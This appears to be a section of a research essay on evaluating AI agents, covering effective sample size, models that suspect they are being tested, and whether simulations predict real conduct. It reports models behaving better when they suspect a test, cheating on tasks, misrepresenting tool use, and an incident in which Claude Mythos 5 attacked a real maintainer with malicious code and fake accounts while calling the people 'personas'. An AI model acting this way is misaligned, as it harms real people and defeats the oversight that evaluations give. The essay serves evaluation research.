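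As with the AI Village, one run like this shows that an agent can do something, but not how often it would. A few runs without unsafe behavior are also weak evidence that an agent is safe, as Ash's 14 refusals were.

The researchers accept that such tests can't rank models, because two runs of the same model may differ more than runs of two different models. They also warn that an analysis of long logs may miss important events. Using a ledger check in Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues showed that an AI judge reading logs can also raise false alarms.

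### Ten agents are not ten observations

A town of ten agents looks like a larger sample than a single agent, but the agents influence one another. Suppose researchers measure how often each of n agents steals, and average the results. If each result has variance σ² and every pair of agents has correlation ρ, the average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average over m independent agents would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

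m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten agents and ρ = 0.8, this is 10/8.2, or about 1.2, so the ten agents provide only slightly more information than one.

| Correlation ρ | One town of 10 | One town of 100 | Ten towns of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 12 |

Making the town bigger hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/ρ. Running more towns does help.

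The correlation of 0.8 is only an illustration, and the true value can't be estimated from a single run. All the agents in a run live through the same events, so more runs are needed to see how they would behave under different events. Flora and Anchor behaved very differently in Emergence World's mixed town, but that doesn't prove the correlation was low, because both might have been much calmer in a rerun without the first fire. Successive days aren't independent observations either, since each agent starts the day with memories of the day before.

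Researchers need more runs to detect smaller differences between models. If every town run on one model collapses and no town run on another does, four runs per model are enough for statistical significance (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p ≈ 0.03). For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between collapse rates of 10% and 30%, researchers need about 62 runs per model.

If one run cost as much as a month of the AI Village did in June 2026, eight runs would cost about $80,000 and 124 runs about $1.24 million. Running 124 solo vending years with GPT-6 Astra would cost roughly $100,000. Large differences, such as the one between the Claude and Grok towns, are therefore fairly affordable to confirm, but moderate ones, including many of those in cartel counts from the vending games, are expensive to confirm.

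### Models that suspect a test

More runs don't help if the agents behave differently because they suspect a test. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a score that comes closer to measuring this. Anthropic used readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice, and found that it did in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, the score doesn't show the direction or size of the change. A model that suspects it is being tested might refuse a bribe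 it would otherwise take, or it might only word its refusal more carefully.

Some experiments have measured how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that invites cheating, telling the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results tentative. On an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 still cheated.

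Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles on long tasks in safety tests than in comparable real use. This contrasts with the results above, which suggest that tests make models look better than they are. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true objective improved its results substantially, and telling it a false objective made them worse.

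A plausible reason is that an agent will try to get around a restriction if it takes it for a puzzle. This matters for the vending simulations, where the emphasis on the final balance could lead an agent to conclude that the test measures profit and that nobody is checking its honesty. peralice's added line also hinted at an objective, which may be why it affected Fable 5.2.

Evaluation awareness is less of a problem for tests of ability. In the iPhone test, researchers told the agent it was being evaluated, because any agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, regardless of whether it knows it is being tested.

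### Do long, messy worlds reduce suspicion?

Realistic material does seem to reduce it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a model write a new one. They then asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use:

| Material | Share that GPT-5.2 classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% |
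| Real conversations with a new reply | 5.1% |
| Six kinds of ordinary test | 98.9% to 100% |

The model relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Some of the ordinary tests were coding tasks with many steps, and GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of those too, so having many steps is evidently not enough to make a test look real.

A longer run could make an agent more likely to suspect that it is in a simulation, because it has more chances to notice something odd. If each hour had a 2% chance of producing a detail that revealed the simulation, an agent would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one in 100 hours (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). It could then save that suspicion to its memory and reread it in every later session.

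Models can suspect they are in a simulation even when their surroundings are real. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote of "the simulation" in the AI Village, where the internet and the people are real. Claude Fable 5 made similar remarks in Vending-Bench, which is a simulation. To isolate the effect of run length on this suspicion, researchers could run the same environment for an hour and for a month, then compare how often per hour agents question whether it is real.

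### When the target was real

A model may also say that its world is simulated as an excuse. In July 2026, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In one run, the model attacked a real, unrelated software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, while calling the people it targeted "personas". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

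Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model attacked because it believed that the maintainer was simulated. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They stopped the record just before the model submitted the malicious code, and had the scaffold's usual process summarise the work so far.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.
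3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another model made up the responses of its tools, so nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed.

After the researchers added about four pieces of evidence that a real person would suffer, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section saying DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in only three of 25 runs.

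Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the models of motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A model that was merely confused would presumably make some mistakes in the other direction.

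One weakness of the replay is that it was a simulation. Mythos 5 might have given the expected answer to a direct question while still doubting the additions when it acted. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often. The results for other models also depended on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When they were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions. However, the original attack targeted a real person on the real internet, so the behaviour isn't merely a product of the replay.

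Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says its world is simulated. Good conduct is harder to interpret when the model suspects it is being tested. Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replay, and the researchers think this may be partly because it more often considered that it might be in an alignment test. The same suspicion could partly explain its refusals to join cartels in the vending games. Misconduct can also be hard to interpret, since Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that some of it may occur only because the model has misunderstood what a test is for.

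### Finding the cause

An agent's conduct in a shared world may come from its model, its scaffold, its memory or the other agents. The simplest way to separate these is to change one and keep the rest the same:

| Possible cause | What to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Give another model the same role and memory | Järviniemi and colleagues gave the edited summaries to several models |
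| Scaffold | Run the same model with different software | The AI Village's second copy of Opus 4.5 |
| Memory | Edit or erase what the agent has stored | The 16 additions to Mythos 5's summary |
| Other agents | Replace the neighbours and keep the agent | A scripted arsonist in a peaceful town, as suggested earlier for Kade |

Changing one thing at a time can miss effects that need two causes together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A commits no crimes per 100 actions among calm neighbours and one among violent neighbours, while model B commits one among calm neighbours. If the two effects simply added up, model B would commit two among violent neighbours. If it actually commits ten, eight of them come from the combination, which only a run with both changes can reveal. Testing every combination of two models, two scaffolds, two memories and two sets of neighbours takes 16 worlds,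 compared with five for a baseline and four single changes. At four runs per world, that is 64 runs instead of 20.

Restarting from a saved state takes less compute, because researchers don't have to repeat the weeks that led up to an event. They can also use saved states to find out when the event became likely. For instance, they could restart a town 20 times each from day 1, day 5 and day 9. If an agent became an arsonist in 2 of the runs from day 1, 3 from day 5 and 16 from day 9, the important change probably happened between day 5 and day 9. They could then remove individual memories from that period to test their effect.

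This works only if the researchers have saved everything that matters, including the other agents' memories and the state of the world. They can't reset the internet, which is one reason Järviniemi and colleagues had to simulate it. They also can't make people in a chat community forget the first run.

Runs restarted from the same moment also share the same history. The 25 runs with the order not to attack show how Mythos 5 acts once it has planned an attack, but not how often it plans one. Other models in the replay started with a plan that they might never have made themselves. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore built 100 new scenarios in which eight models started from the beginning, and found similar attacks by models other than Mythos 5.

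### Does a simulation predict real conduct?

Even a well-explained result may not carry over to real use. Williams and colleagues checked this for ordinary chat. They replayed conversations from earlier models to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about its use of tools, before they looked at the real figures. They also made similar retrospective forecasts for earlier models, using about 1.3 million conversations in total.

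OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a fairly small median forecasting error, a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 cases per 100,000 replies, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or about 7. For forbidden content whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. Tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before got seven right.

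A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the preceding model, did about as well overall. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, and the simpler forecast was more accurate in the other nine. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in eight of those. But that comparison favours the simulation, because it includes only categories in which the simpler forecast was badly wrong.

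The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

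Simulated towns and shops could have the same problem, because designers invent their tools, laws and neighbours. If a small mismatch in software can cause a 21-fold error, the number of fires in Emergence World can't serve as a forecast. Comparisons between models may be more reliable, but they also get worse when the material is less realistic. When Williams and colleagues used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones, their predictions of which of two models would behave better were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

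There is less evidence about agents on long tasks. Williams and colleagues replayed 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with another model imitating the tools. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, a third model could hardly distinguish its responses from those of the real tools. For a simulated town with no real counterpart, there are no such records for a model to imitate. OpenAI also drew on real events after incidents with a long-running model, when it built tests from the failures it had seen. It found that improving the model's results on these tests made the model's behaviour safer in real use.

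None of these methods is suited to measuring rare disasters. OpenAI's simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It also covers only one reply to one person, so it would miss a false claim that spreads through a group over several days.

Andon Labs is well placed to test whether a model's behavior in a simulated business predicts its behavior in a real one, since it has run both simulated and real vending machines. It could publish a ranking of five models by how often they lie to suppliers in the simulation, then give each model several real machines for a few months with the same instructions. If the real machines produced the same ranking, that would be strong evidence that the simulation is predictive, because two random rankings of five models match only once in 120 times.
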